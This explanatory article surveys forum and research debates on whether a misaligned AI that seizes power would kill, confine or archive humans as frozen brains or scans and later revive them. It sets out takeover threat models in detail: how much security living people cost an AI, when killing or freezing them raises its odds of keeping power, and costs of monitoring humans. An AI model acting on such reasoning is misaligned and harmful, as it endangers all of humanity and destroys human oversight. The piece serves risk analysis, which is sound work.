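# Archiving humans during an AI takeover and reviving them later

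## What archiving and reviving people would involve

In writing about AI risk, archiving people means turning them into records that neither think nor act, such as frozen brains or brain scans, while leaving open the possibility of making them conscious again. The idea is part of a wider debate about what would happen to humans if an AI took power against their wishes. Most participants ask whether the AI would kill everyone or leave some people alive. Archiving falls between those outcomes, and few writers have given it more than a sentence or two.

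Archiving people becomes worth considering when two conditions hold. First, an AI system with goals its developers never intended has taken control of most of the world, or is close to doing so, but its hold is still weak. Billions of people remain at large, some with weapons and some with the computers and knowledge to build another AI, and together they could still remove it from power. Second, the AI has a very small reason to keep those people. It may care about them slightly, or it may expect some other party to reward it for their survival. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI that would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

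A reason that small would justify only small sacrifices. Greenblatt thinks it could be enough to stop an AI from letting people die as a by-product of its industrial growth, but he doubts that it would do much where killing people helps the AI to take or keep power. Archiving might avoid this problem, since a frozen person cannot fire a missile or train a rival system. An AI that would refuse even a slight extra risk for the sake of living people might still provide a freezer or a data store. Greenblatt's post does not make this argument, which holds only if freezing or scanning people is quick and safe enough for the AI to attempt.

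Words such as "care" and "reason" describe which outcomes the AI spends resources on. The argument does not need the AI to feel anything.

### The four options

An AI in this position can kill people, leave them free, confine them or archive them.

| Option | What happens to people | Can they threaten the AI in the meantime? | Can the AI have the same people alive later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | They die, and nobody preserves their brains | No | No |
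| Leave free | They go on living where they are | Yes | Yes |
| Confine | They live in shelters or reserves under guard | Less, for as long as the guard holds | Yes |
| Archive | They become records | No | Only if the records are good enough and the AI chooses to revive them |

In the bleakest form of confinement Greenblatt describes, an AI with a tiny motive to preserve people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while housing the population in a shelter. He thinks keeping the Earth in good condition would take the most resources, keeping human bodies alive would take fewer, and keeping people only as uploads (computer models of their brains) would take the fewest.

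An AI could mix these options, or move people from one to another over time. It could confine free people, archive confined people and, if revival works, bring archived people back to life. Killing someone is permanent unless the AI freezes or scans the brain in the short interval before it decays, and revival later works.

### Takeover and the insecure period

Here, "takeover" means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans without their agreement. This follows Greenblatt's definition, under which an AI is misaligned if it goes egregiously against its developer's intentions and no other human group controls it. He excludes cases where AIs buy their power from humans in deals that they largely honour, and cases where emulated humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

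In another post, *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict*, Greenblatt uses "AI takeover" more loosely, for any case in which misaligned AIs acquire most of the influence over the future. That includes entirely legal routes, such as AIs gaining property rights and then growing extremely rich. The narrow sense suits the question of archiving better, because an AI that grew rich under human law, with human consent, would have much less reason to archive people.

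The insecure period is the time during which humans, or AIs they might build, could still cause the AI to lose its position. It can begin before the takeover and continue after it. Greenblatt points out that an AI may come out of a takeover without total dominance, with humans still at least a slight threat, and that exterminating most people might then raise its odds of keeping power. When the period ends matters because an AI that nobody can threaten would need a motive other than security to archive people, such as curiosity or trade.

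### What counts as a record

The simplest record is a preserved body or brain. Cryonics organisations already sell a version of this. Soon after a person's legal death, they cool the body to a temperature at which decay nearly stops, then store it in the hope that someone will one day be able to repair it. An AI could try to repair the tissue until it works again, or it could scan the tissue later and work from the data. Until the tissue is repaired or scanned, it is the only record, and it will be lost if the cooling fails.

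A scan records a brain's cells, the connections between them, and whatever else about their condition the method captures. An AI could copy a scan many times and keep the copies far apart. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum analysis of how soon brain emulation could arrive, estimates that preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain would take months with the methods that researchers can now foresee. The slicing destroys the brain, so only the data remain. To turn a scan into a working model, someone also needs the rules by which brain cells respond to one another. The same analysis treats measuring these responses as a separate job, which would also take months unless simulations could replace most of the experiments. An AI could therefore hold scans of people long before it knew how to run them, without being sure that it would ever learn.

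A further step is to archive a person as a paused emulation. An emulation, or upload, is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson gave an early description in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagined a time when people could model the brain's small parts, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells, without understanding how the brain as a whole is organised. Someone could then copy the parts and their connections and run the copy. To pause an emulation, the AI stops the program and saves its state. The person experiences nothing while it is stopped.

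Running an emulation costs far more than storing one. The forum analysis estimates that a single running emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip), costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Eight billion people would need at least 80 trillion such chips. At those rates, a newly dominant AI could not run everyone even if it wanted to. It would have to leave nearly all of them paused, or keep the scans and build the emulations later. The analysis also predicts that emulation will arrive several years after human-level AI, so an AI that took over early might have to rely on frozen tissue. A much more capable AI might do all of this faster and more cheaply, but nobody knows by how much.

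Revival means making a conscious person again from any of these records, in a body or as a running emulation.

Genome banks and libraries are not records under this definition, although an AI might well keep both. It could grow a new human population from stored genomes, but none of those people would be anyone who had lived before. Identical twins, for example, start from the same genome but are two people with different memories. A library of everything humans have written would let an AI reconstruct languages, laws and much of history. It would contain very little about most individuals, because they have written almost nothing about most of what they remember. An AI could therefore preserve the species and much of its culture while every person alive at the takeover is lost. Greenblatt draws a similar line when he defines extinction. He does not count human-like beings that an AI might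 create later if they do not really descend from, or continue, the people now living.

### Where the idea comes from

Brain preservation and uploading are old proposals, developed for people who wanted to live longer. The idea that a hostile AI might apply them to a whole population appears in scattered remarks, several of them from a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place.

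In the 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and because a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he doubted an AI would be wholly indifferent. He estimated that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a tiny preference either way would determine whether it did so. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, far below the 99% he thought others assumed.

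Soares agreed in his reply that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, a possibility he had raised in earlier writing, but he did not think it helped the optimists much. He wrote that people who ask why an AI would kill them are wondering why it would not leave them alone or trade with them, which is different from selling their stored brains to a third party. Later in the thread he listed the sale among "galaxy-brained" reasons for an AI to care about humans, which he found relatively implausible but did not reject with high confidence. He also would not say an AI had spared humanity if it only built an optimised facsimile of it.

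In the same thread, Greenblatt gave his own estimate of the chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people, conditional on a misaligned takeover. He put it at 50% and later revised it down to about 20%. He did not count it as killing if the AI "cryonically preserves everyone's brains and then revives people later", so preserving people without ever reviving them would not qualify for this exclusion. Some of the futures in which, by his count, the AI spares most of humanity may therefore be ones in which everyone is cryonically preserved for years or centuries, but he gave no figure for how many.

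### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known depiction of an AI that archives people is in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from April 2025. The archive appears in one of its two endings, in which an American AI company and its Chinese competitor keep racing. The two countries' misaligned AIs make a deal and hand over to a single successor, Consensus-1. By late 2029 people generally understand that the AIs could overpower them. In 2030, after about three months of building around human settlements, Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans impede its expansion too much. It kills almost everyone within hours, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

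In the story, robots scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival". A footnote adds, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." By 2035 a memory bank holds genomes and, "when appropriate", brain scans of all animals and plants, including humans, as "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era". No one has been revived when the story ends.

In this ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 kills people and then scans the newly dead, at a point when humans have already lost any real power to stop it. Greenblatt noted in the comments under his 2025 post that killing people at that point did almost nothing for the AI's prospects of takeover. The scans look like a low-effort afterthought to killings that had other causes, which differs from the case of an AI that archives people for its own safety. The scenario therefore illustrates how few resources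 a powerful AI might need to record people, but it is a poor guide to what a weak AI would do. It also doesn't describe a scanning method or address whether the copies would be good enough for revival.

The same ending includes bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, which sit in office-like rooms and approve excitedly of everything. They exist because they satisfy some of the drives of Agent-4, the earlier American AI whose goals Consensus-1 partly inherited. Consensus-1 therefore has a drive for something like human company, but it satisfies that drive by making new creatures while the scans of real people stay in the memory bank, which makes their revival seem less likely.

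### What would have to hold

There appears to be no full-length treatment of archiving as a choice for an AI during a takeover. The debate is mostly in comment threads, in passages a few sentences long. Under Greenblatt's 2025 post, one commenter compared the cost of keeping humans alive for generations with the cost of storing them "on ice" and turning them back on if a buyer appeared. Another pointed out that an AI might keep its uploads paused indefinitely. Greenblatt agreed that a paused upload which never runs again amounts to a death, but he expected an AI with any motive at all to run some of them. He described the post as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and the probabilities in these threads are personal guesses with no model or data behind them.

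The scattered remarks still fit together as a chain of separate claims, which can fail at different points:

1. Living people must be a real cost to the AI during the insecure period. If they are not, it has no security reason to freeze anyone.
2. The AI's reason for keeping people must be one that a record can serve. An AI that wants something to sell might be content with a full freezer, while an AI that wants people to lead good lives gets nothing from it until it revives them.
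3. If it freezes people, the process must preserve whatever makes them the individuals they are.
4. If it scans them, the data must capture the same thing, including anything that a map of the brain's wiring leaves out.
5. Archiving billions of people must look better to the AI than killing them, which is simpler, or guarding them in shelters, which keeps them alive.
6. The records must last, and the AI must at some point decide that opening them is worth the trouble and the risk.
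7. The person who wakes must be the one who went into storage. If it is only someone very like them, the AI may have what it wanted and the original person will have gained nothing.

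## What living people cost an AI that is not yet secure

Freezing people would make an AI safer only if they could otherwise hurt it. The security cost of living people is the chance that the AI loses its position because they are alive and able to act, plus the resources it uses to lower that chance.

If an AI has only a very weak reason to keep people, a very small security risk is enough to outweigh it. Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for human survival, the generous end of the range Greenblatt considers. If it weighs risks in proportion to their size, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad for it as the certain loss of a billionth of everything. It would leave people free only while they added less risk than that. A one-in-a-million chance that they would unseat it is a thousand times too high, so this AI would not leave them free even if they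 would almost certainly fail.

### Where the cost comes from

A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about people launching missiles, building a competing AI or sabotaging its plans. Watching people closely enough to prevent this would also take resources.

An AI's own actions partly determine how much open fighting it faces. In the same comments, Greenblatt argued that an AI which is steadily gaining power has little reason to kill large numbers of people, because the killing would make events less predictable and could provoke a stronger response. An AI that most people still find useful may meet no armed opposition, while one that has started rounding people up would probably meet a great deal. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* also pointed out that a weaker AI may try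 to wipe out humanity and fail before a stronger one succeeds. The survivors would presumably be on their guard.

Sabotage needs far fewer people than a war. An AI that took power early would probably still run on power stations, data centres and chip factories that humans built and still maintained, and a few staff could do it serious harm. People in these threads mention this danger only in passing, and nobody quantifies it.

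Soares is most concerned about the rival superintelligence that humanity might build next. He accepts that humanity alone might stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but thinks a second could be a real problem for it. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a superintelligence would build successors far better than humans could, so its harder problem would be making those successors share its goals. Another reader replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The commenter agreed, but thought human-built AIs would matter only if progress levelled off soon after the human level, so that the first AI could not pull far ahead.

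This objection is strong once an AI has pulled ahead, but much weaker at the start, when a human project might be only months behind. The commenter made the same distinction, saying that the worry about rivals applies to the transition, while the AI's dominance is incomplete. The commenter added that humans closely allied with another superintelligent AI could remain dangerous for longer.

Monitoring people reduces the other three dangers, but the resources this takes depend on how hard people try to evade it. Soares stresses that the monitoring would have to detect and stop attempts to build a competitor while the people making those attempts tried to subvert it.

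### Why the cost is highest early

At first, humans hold most of the weapons, factories and chips, and the AI has little to spare. It cannot use the machines guarding people to secure its position. Later, its machines multiply while the human threat stays roughly the same size, so the same precautions take up a shrinking share of its resources.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano says he thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially a weak AI, which might find it hard to stop people from being a threat in any other way. He calls the benefit of killing them a "rounding error" for a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could leave people alive by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources, and would face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from them.

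These figures fall just inside what an AI with a billionth-sized motive would accept. For an AI with a motive of only a trillionth, a risk close to one in a billion would still be far too high, although it could devote slightly more resources to precautions. Christiano's figures are for the risk of "serious inconvenience", which is milder than losing power, so the risk of losing power would be lower. The figures are rough guesses, but they imply that the security risk could eventually become small enough for even an AI with a very weak motive to accept.

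*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum post, similarly concludes that keeping humanity alive takes few resources once AIs have a strong enough advantage over it, including over any danger it might pose in future. The necessary infrastructure would use only a fraction of the resources set aside for humans. The post adds that this helps only if the AIs are aligned enough with human interests that they would not allow extinction anyway.

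Early on, the AI may also need people. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer of them could help it keep human allies during a transitional period. The commenter who listed missiles and sabotage thought that an AI would do best to kill people once it or humanity had built enough robots. Until then, freezing workers would damage the AI nearly as much as killing them. Security could therefore be a reason to archive large numbers of people mainly after machines can do the necessary work and before the AI is safe from the remaining people.

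How long an AI stays insecure depends partly on how many AIs are competing. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs, in which a lead of a couple of days could decide who gets most of the resources. An AI in such a conflict would have very little to spare for guarding people. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. Another commenter in the thread expected competing AIs to cooperate against humans while fighting each other, much as rival colonial powers did, and thought they would look like a single AI to humans. If Soares is right, the insecure period might be too short for archiving to be worth setting up. A long contest would leave more time for archiving, but would also give each AI better uses for its machines.

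### Killing, guarding or disarming people

Soares argues that it would probably be easier for an AI to take people apart for their materials than to build infrastructure that could withstand whatever superintelligence they built next. He asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and says that taking people apart also sounds much easier than monitoring them.

In a reply in the thread, someone who appears to be Carl Shulman, a researcher on the economics of advanced AI, disputes that monitoring humans would take many resources. He writes that an AI society could keep several superintelligent AI police for every human, and that running them would not take much compared with the energy the human's own body uses. The police could also help run a human habitat or retirement home and control its technical infrastructure. In his view, this would take only some extra copies of the "impregnable"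 AI and robotic systems that the society would already be using everywhere else.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour in electricity, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. A whole body at rest uses roughly 100 watts. If AI systems ever matched the brain's efficiency, five AI guards would use about as much power as the person they were watching.

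Today's hardware is a long way from that. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a guard that needed its own chip would use about seven times as much power as the person's body. At that rate, guarding eight billion people would take eight billion chips, far more than have ever been made. An AI might need far fewer, since it could share each chip among many guards and would not need to watch infants or the very ill as closely as engineers. Even so, Shulman's estimate is for an AI society that already has abundant machines. It is little help in judging how many chips and how much power monitoring would take in the first months after a takeover, when Soares's argument is strongest.

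Soares's post is about an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. Such an AI would kill them even if that were only slightly easier than guarding them. If the AI has some small reason to keep people alive, its choice depends on how much easier killing is. Soares does not estimate this, and Shulman and Christiano both think the difference is tiny in the late stage.

Another commenter, who thought it would be even easier, suggested that the AI could destroy human technology instead of killing or watching people. They argued that humans have changed little biologically in 200,000 years, and that eight billion people without technology could not build a rival superintelligence any time soon. But the commenter conceded that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on a global supply chain to survive.

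This proposal is at least right that people are dangerous mostly because of their machines. Someone without chips, electricity or industry cannot train an AI, whatever they know. Taking these away would reduce the threat of a rival AI much more than the threat of violence, since hungry people who know who took their power supply would have strong reason to attack what remains. An AI that still relied on human-built factories would have to seize them and keep people out rather than destroy them, so it would still need guards.

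### How many people the takeover itself might kill

If leaving people alive makes an AI much less secure, it has more reason to kill them while it is taking power. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt counts these deaths separately from those that industrial expansion would cause later. The takeover deaths include people whom an AI kills to improve its chance of taking or keeping power, and the victims of failed takeover attempts along the way.

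Assuming that industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. This implies that about a fifth of people would die on average in the other 95% of cases, though he says the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. He expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share, since they would find it harder to be confident of winning otherwise. He also thinks that having many rogue AIs makes mass death more likely, because only one of them needs to be in a position to benefit from it.

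Greenblatt's estimate is not higher partly because of an analogy with human coups, which he says are surprisingly bloodless, often because avoiding bloodshed is the plotters' best strategy. Several commenters rejected the comparison. People who seize a country usually want a population to rule, and they may face sanctions if they massacre it, but an AI might need neither subjects nor trade. On the need for subjects, Greenblatt replied that countries whose wealth is mostly mineral need very few citizens. He conceded that indiscriminate killing might help an AI takeover although it does little for a human coup, but he still thought the advantage of avoiding bloodshed carried over to AI. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. Nobody in the exchange had an answer, although the death toll depends heavily on it.

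John Clark Levin, writing on LessWrong in 2026, objected that Greenblatt gives too much weight to intermediate outcomes. He finds it unlikely that people would die passively as a by-product of industry, because they would resist desperately if faced with boiling oceans. They would then either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or be exterminated as a threat. He compares this to an army that protects its civilians while it holds out and leaves them open to massacre once it breaks. Hospitals, power grids and supply chains would be part of the defence, and deaths would rise suddenly when they failed.

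His other comparison is with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that do kill someone, about half kill everyone on board. Few crashes have exactly the speed and angle that would kill about half the passengers, and he thinks few superintelligences would have the particular mix of power and goals that would kill about half of humanity. He gives the following estimates:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny fraction of people surviving in zoo-like conditions
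- 8% for a superintelligence killing more than 1% of people but fewer than 99%
- 63% for it killing less than 1%

These figures cover all futures, including those with no takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, well above Greenblatt's overall estimate of about half. Levin does not show how he got 89%, but it follows if takeovers make up only the first two groups and the middle group loses half its people on average: (29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%. On that reading, he gives almost no weight to a takeover that kills hardly anyone, which Greenblatt considers possible.

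Levin's point about resistance seems stronger than his airliner comparison. Nobody decides how many passengers a crash will kill, but an AI could decide how many people to kill, and it might want to eliminate armed opponents while keeping allies or workers. His middle group is also so wide that it would include a takeover no deadlier than the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the world's population. Levin adds that a rogue AI may not behave rationally, because current systems often defy people while in a hallucinatory or malicious state. Such an AI might kill everyone even if that greatly harmed its own interests, and a small reason for keeping people would be unlikely to stop it.

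### What archiving could save

A frozen person is harmless and needs storage instead of a guard. But the AI has to find and capture people before it can freeze them, and until then they are as dangerous as anyone else. In the desperate struggle Levin describes, most of the burden people place on the AI comes before capture, so archiving cannot reduce it. Archiving might even add to that burden, because people who learned that an AI was freezing their neighbours would have a new reason to fight.

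An AI could avoid capturing people alive by killing them first and preserving their brains afterwards. The killing would then provide all the security, and the preservation would only use extra resources. Freezing people alive would make the AI no safer than killing them, since the dead are equally harmless. Compared with confining people, freezing them would save the resources needed to guard them and remove the risk of escape or revolt, from the moment of capture until the AI is so far ahead that neither matters.

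That saving would be largest for an AI that captured many people early and stayed vulnerable for years. It would be close to nothing for an AI like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, which turned on people only after they could no longer stop it. By then, guards of the kind Shulman describes might already have needed few resources.

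## Whether a record would satisfy the AI's reasons for keeping people

Since freezing people makes an AI no safer than killing them, it would go to the extra trouble only if a frozen person still gave it some of what it wanted from a living one, and that depends on why it wanted people at all. Writers on the subject suggest seven reasons:

- It respects what existing people want, and most of them want to stay alive.
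- It likes humans, or likes having some around.
- It wants to study them.
- It may find a use for them later and does not want to rule that out.
- It may meet aliens who would pay for them.
- It may engage in acausal trade, which means cooperating with agents it cannot communicate with, each side acting on its prediction of what the other would do.
- It suspects that it is inside a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation is watching how it treats people.

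Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, sets out most of the self-interested reasons. He wrote the paper for AIs to read, hoping to persuade even one with no interest in people that killing them would be a mistake. He sums up the AI's choice in an equation, where U is the value of something to the AI by the standard of its own goals:

U(preserving people) = U(satisfying the simulation's owners) + U(other uses of people) + U(keeping acausal deals) − U(removing the risk people pose) − U(their atoms and habitat)

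Turchin argues that at every stage of the AI's development, the benefits of keeping people outweigh the risk they pose and the room they take up, though he gives no firm figures for the benefits. A frozen person poses no risk and takes up almost no room, so the result depends on how much of the benefit is left when the AI has only a record. Turchin's equation has no term for caring about people because he is arguing with an AI that may not care.

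### Respecting people and liking them

In another exchange with Soares, Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. For example, he said people care a little about actual cows getting what they want, and a better-looking cow-shaped object would not satisfy that concern. He thought humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of weak agents in general, and he found it strange to be confident that AIs would care a million times less.

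If an AI keeps people out of respect for them, a record does not serve that motive until the AI revives them. The AI might still archive people if it thought they would otherwise die. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could naturally follow a rule against uploading people who regard uploading as death unless there are no better options. There might be no better options before the AI has secured its position. If it could not safely confine people, it might conclude that freezing them was the most it could do, and it would then have a reason to revive them once it was secure.

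The strength of the AI's motive for keeping people also matters. Christiano thought the difference between a stored brain-state and a living person was important for an AI with a trillionth-sized motive, but he did not think people would have to die if the motive were a billionth.

Soares doubted that an AI's kindness would take a form people wanted. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same money could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might similarly want to improve humans. Christiano answered that people trying to help creatures usually try something else if the creatures hate the help. By the end of the exchange, Soares allowed at least a 1-in-1,000 chance that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. Such an AI would find a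 stored emulation much easier to edit than a living person.

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt asked sceptics to suppose that humans stayed in control and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their planet. He asked whether humans would do something to them as bad as killing them. One commenter replied that humans might upload the aliens whether they liked it or not, since this would let humans simulate vastly more aliens, or more humans, at once. If that is right, even a species that cares about others might decide that a digital copy was good enough.

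An AI could like humans without respecting them, and its liking may not extend to existing people in particular. Another commenter suggested that a fake requiring few resources could satisfy an AI's wish for humans, much as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a more elaborate version of this point to Christiano. He expected an AI that felt some consideration for human-like things to direct it at an exaggerated ideal of a human. For a language model, he speculated, the ideal might be a mind far better than any real person at producing internet text. The office creatures in *AI 2027* are a fictional example of such a substitute.

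Christiano's cow example shows which AIs this worry applies to. An AI that respected people's wishes could not replace them with contented imitations, because an imitation does nothing for the person it imitates. An AI that only enjoyed human company could, and it might keep a few records as templates or just grow new humans from stored genomes.

### Whether slight caring leads to slight spending

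Respect and liking would help people only if an AI that cared a little about them also used a little of its resources on them. A commenter under Greenblatt's post called it a fallacy to infer the second from the first. Sparing the Earth might mean giving up one galaxy that the AI could otherwise have colonised. Even if that is only a billionth of the galaxies it can reach, it still has a hundred billion stars. The commenter compared the AI to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. Unless they want variety, they eat only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. By the same reasoning, an AI choosing what to do with each galaxy would pick whatever it valued most, and would never choose to spare humans.

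Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means the AI would actually give up a billionth or trillionth of what it has, however large that is in absolute terms. The fruit buyer, he said, only slightly prefers apples to nothing. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would spare nobody, since it would have no reason to favour the matter people were using. But he said humans often care about more than final arrangements, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

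The commenter accepted that people often care in proportion to what they have, but thought this a poor model of AI systems trained by reward (reinforcement learning). Another reader thought this kind of caring especially unlikely in a superintelligence because it would cripple many of its general abilities. Greenblatt said it was not obvious to him that every advanced mind would value resources linearly. A third critic described two other ways an AI could care about people and still give them nothing. It might care just as much about a vast number of other things, which together outweighed people. Or it might consider each block of resources in turn and never find that giving it to people was the best use. This critic saw no reason to think Greenblatt's version noticeably more likely than these two.

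Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how an AI would make such a choice. Greenblatt's examples all come from human behaviour, and humans have never faced a choice on the scale of planets and galaxies.

The peaches objection applies to records as well as to living people. Keeping a freezer takes far fewer resources than keeping the Earth, but an AI that puts all matter to its best use would have a better use for the freezer. The objection does not weaken the self-interested reasons for keeping people. Someone who eats only peaches will still store apples if they expect to trade them for more peaches than storage uses up.

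The commenter also argued that an AI would be much less likely to spare the Earth if doing so took many steps. Suppose an AI usually picks the option it values most but sometimes picks a lesser one, with the odds depending on how much it values each. It would occasionally spare the Earth in a single choice, but a long plan would give it many chances to switch to something it valued more. An AI with a 90% chance of sticking to its plan at each of ten steps would finish it only about 35% of the time. Archiving is a long plan because the AI has to freeze people, keep maintaining them, and later decide to wake them.

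### Curiosity

Turchin suggests that an AI would want to know how likely its own development was and what kinds of AI it might meet in space. To find out, it would simulate the human past, which it could do better if it had not destroyed the people who lived through it. He adds that each person holds a lot of unique information, which would take few resources to preserve by uploading and be almost impossible to reconstruct later. He imagines an AI keeping data about human history and DNA for billions of years without running anyone.

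In another forum discussion, someone made a similar case for historical simulation. One person replied that an AI's curiosity about aliens would not lengthen or improve the lives of the people it simulated, and if anything suggested short, poor lives like those of most people in history. This person also expected each further study to reveal less, so the work would take up a tiny part of the AI's resources. Others thought that a single generation of living people would supply more than enough data, or that an AI could learn more by raising new humans and experimenting on them.

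For research, a record has advantages over a living person. A good record would preserve people as they were at the takeover, whereas living people age and die, and a captive population would soon stop resembling the one that built the AI. With a record, the AI could run the same person many times under different conditions. But an AI that wanted people only for study would have no reason to make those conditions pleasant. It also might not archive everyone, since a few million brains would probably be enough to answer most of its questions.

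### Keeping options open

Turchin also argues that killing humanity is irreversible, while an AI that refrains can always do it later. He therefore advises an AI that has to kill people "for whatever reason" to put it off for as long as possible and to do it in a way it could undo, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them and keeping the data almost forever. Later, when matter and computing are likely to be cheaper, the AI could use the records to reconstruct people if it had found a use for them.

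An AI that keeps people alive has more options than one that archives them. It can freeze a living person later, but it may be unable to revive a frozen one, and if the freezing destroyed something essential, it might not find out for a long time. Archiving people preserves more options when living people put the AI's whole position at risk. If the AI is already safe, keeping its options open is a reason to leave people alive.

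The value of waiting also shrinks as the AI learns more. One forum commenter replied to arguments like Turchin's as an AI that cared only about making squiggles. The AI would probably keep people around in some form until it knew they were no help, since this takes few resources. But it expected to work out its best strategy eventually and warned people not to count on its uncertainty for long.

### What a buyer would want

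An AI that had no use for people might still sell their stored brain-states to someone who did. Soares thought the buyers could be friendly aliens, who would pay in something the AI wants, such as paperclips, and might then give the people a small place to live. He attributed this outcome to the aliens' compassion and regarded it as a last hope that depends little on anything people do now.

The main argument about what such buyers would want is in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One commenter agreed that an AI had some reason to preserve humanity in case somebody would pay for it, but did not see why this would lead it to leave people free. The commenter compared the problem to Pascal's Wager, which "has to account for multiple gods wanting multiple things." Some buyers might pay more for a humanity that had gone on living with a star system of its own. Others might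 prefer untouched copies in stasis to a humanity "stunted" by millions of years in poor conditions. Others might want people only as curiosities, in which case copies would be enough.

The commenter thought uploads had the most option value because an AI could trade them to the widest range of beings. The AI would have to decide what to do with people before it knew who was out there, how much they would offer, or whether aliens and acausal trade were real. If it uploaded everyone, it could still rebuild the solar system later and put people back in it, losing only the few buyers who insisted on the original people living on without a break. It might also get more for uploads, because collectors would bid against altruists, while only altruists would bid if it left people free.

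Greenblatt replied that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered about as bad as death. He thought somebody would probably pay to keep humans alive, and he expected much of the motive to be giving people what they wanted. He also thought that keeping them physically alive would take only slightly more resources than uploading them. Some bidders might pay specifically to stop the AI from doing things to people that those people saw as equivalent to death.

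The commenter was not persuaded, because aliens could care about so many different things that their wishes were unlikely to match those of living humans. A well-meaning buyer might decide it knew better than people what they would want after a month's thought, or might put them in a pleasant zoo designed partly for other purposes. Aliens might respect human choices about as much as humans respect the choices of trees. The commenter conceded that respect for boundaries is probably more common among possible minds than most values, but still put the chance of the AI preserving humanity for trade in a way that let people straightforwardly survive below 10%.

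The two positions are partly compatible, because the AI could store people centuries before a buyer decides what to do with them. An AI that did not know who its customers would be could freeze people now and later sell them to an altruist who woke them up. Greenblatt's point would count against freezing people only if altruists paid less for those frozen against their will. They might pay less, or nothing, to avoid rewarding AIs for treating people this way.

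Greenblatt also thought an AI might know more about its customers than the commenter assumed. He found it quite plausible that AIs could carry out acausal trade before their industrial growth killed anyone, and he thought the AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027* probably could have done so. He added that the situation is messier if the best takeover strategies involve killing people. A weak AI in a hurry would probably not have worked out the terms of any such deal, so the commenter's argument for storing people is strongest during the insecure period.

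Some buyers might be malicious. Greenblatt mentions, as an unlikely possibility, that someone might use people to make threats, which would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. A stored person would be as useful to a buyer who wanted to make such threats as to a kind one.

### Deals with agents who will never arrive

In acausal trade, the parties never make contact. Suppose another civilisation, in a region the AI can never reach, kept control of its own AI. That civilisation could still work out what kinds of AI are likely to exist elsewhere and what they want. If it predicts that AIs with a goal of making paperclips spare the people who built them, it might use some of its resources to make paperclips. An AI with that goal that predicts this has a reason to spare people, although it will never see the paperclips.

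Greenblatt thinks it would be enough for a tiny fraction of civilisations to offer the AI something in return for sparing people, because sparing them takes so few resources. Habryka pointed out that if those civilisations are humans elsewhere who controlled their AIs, the argument requires humans to have had some chance of success. Greenblatt answers that more competent aliens, or their AIs, could make the offer instead. Soares is sceptical because those making the offer would have so many other things to care about. He asks, "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" and doubts that they would choose a star system for the AI's creators over the alternatives.

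Stored records of people would probably satisfy visiting aliens more often than acausal trade partners. An alien that acquires a record can revive the people itself, whereas an acausal partner benefits only if the AI treats people as the partner wants. If the partner wants people to have good lives, the AI has to keep them alive or revive them. A record that the AI never used would satisfy only a partner that cared about the information surviving.

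### The suspicion of a test

Turchin describes a plan that Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 for deterring a rogue AI. Nelson promised that if humans built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the rogue AIs that might have existed instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity in the simulation. A real rogue AI, unable to tell whether it was in a simulation, would then have a reason to leave people alone. In Christiano's version, humans who survived could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won a conflict, then reward the ones that behaved kindly with resources.

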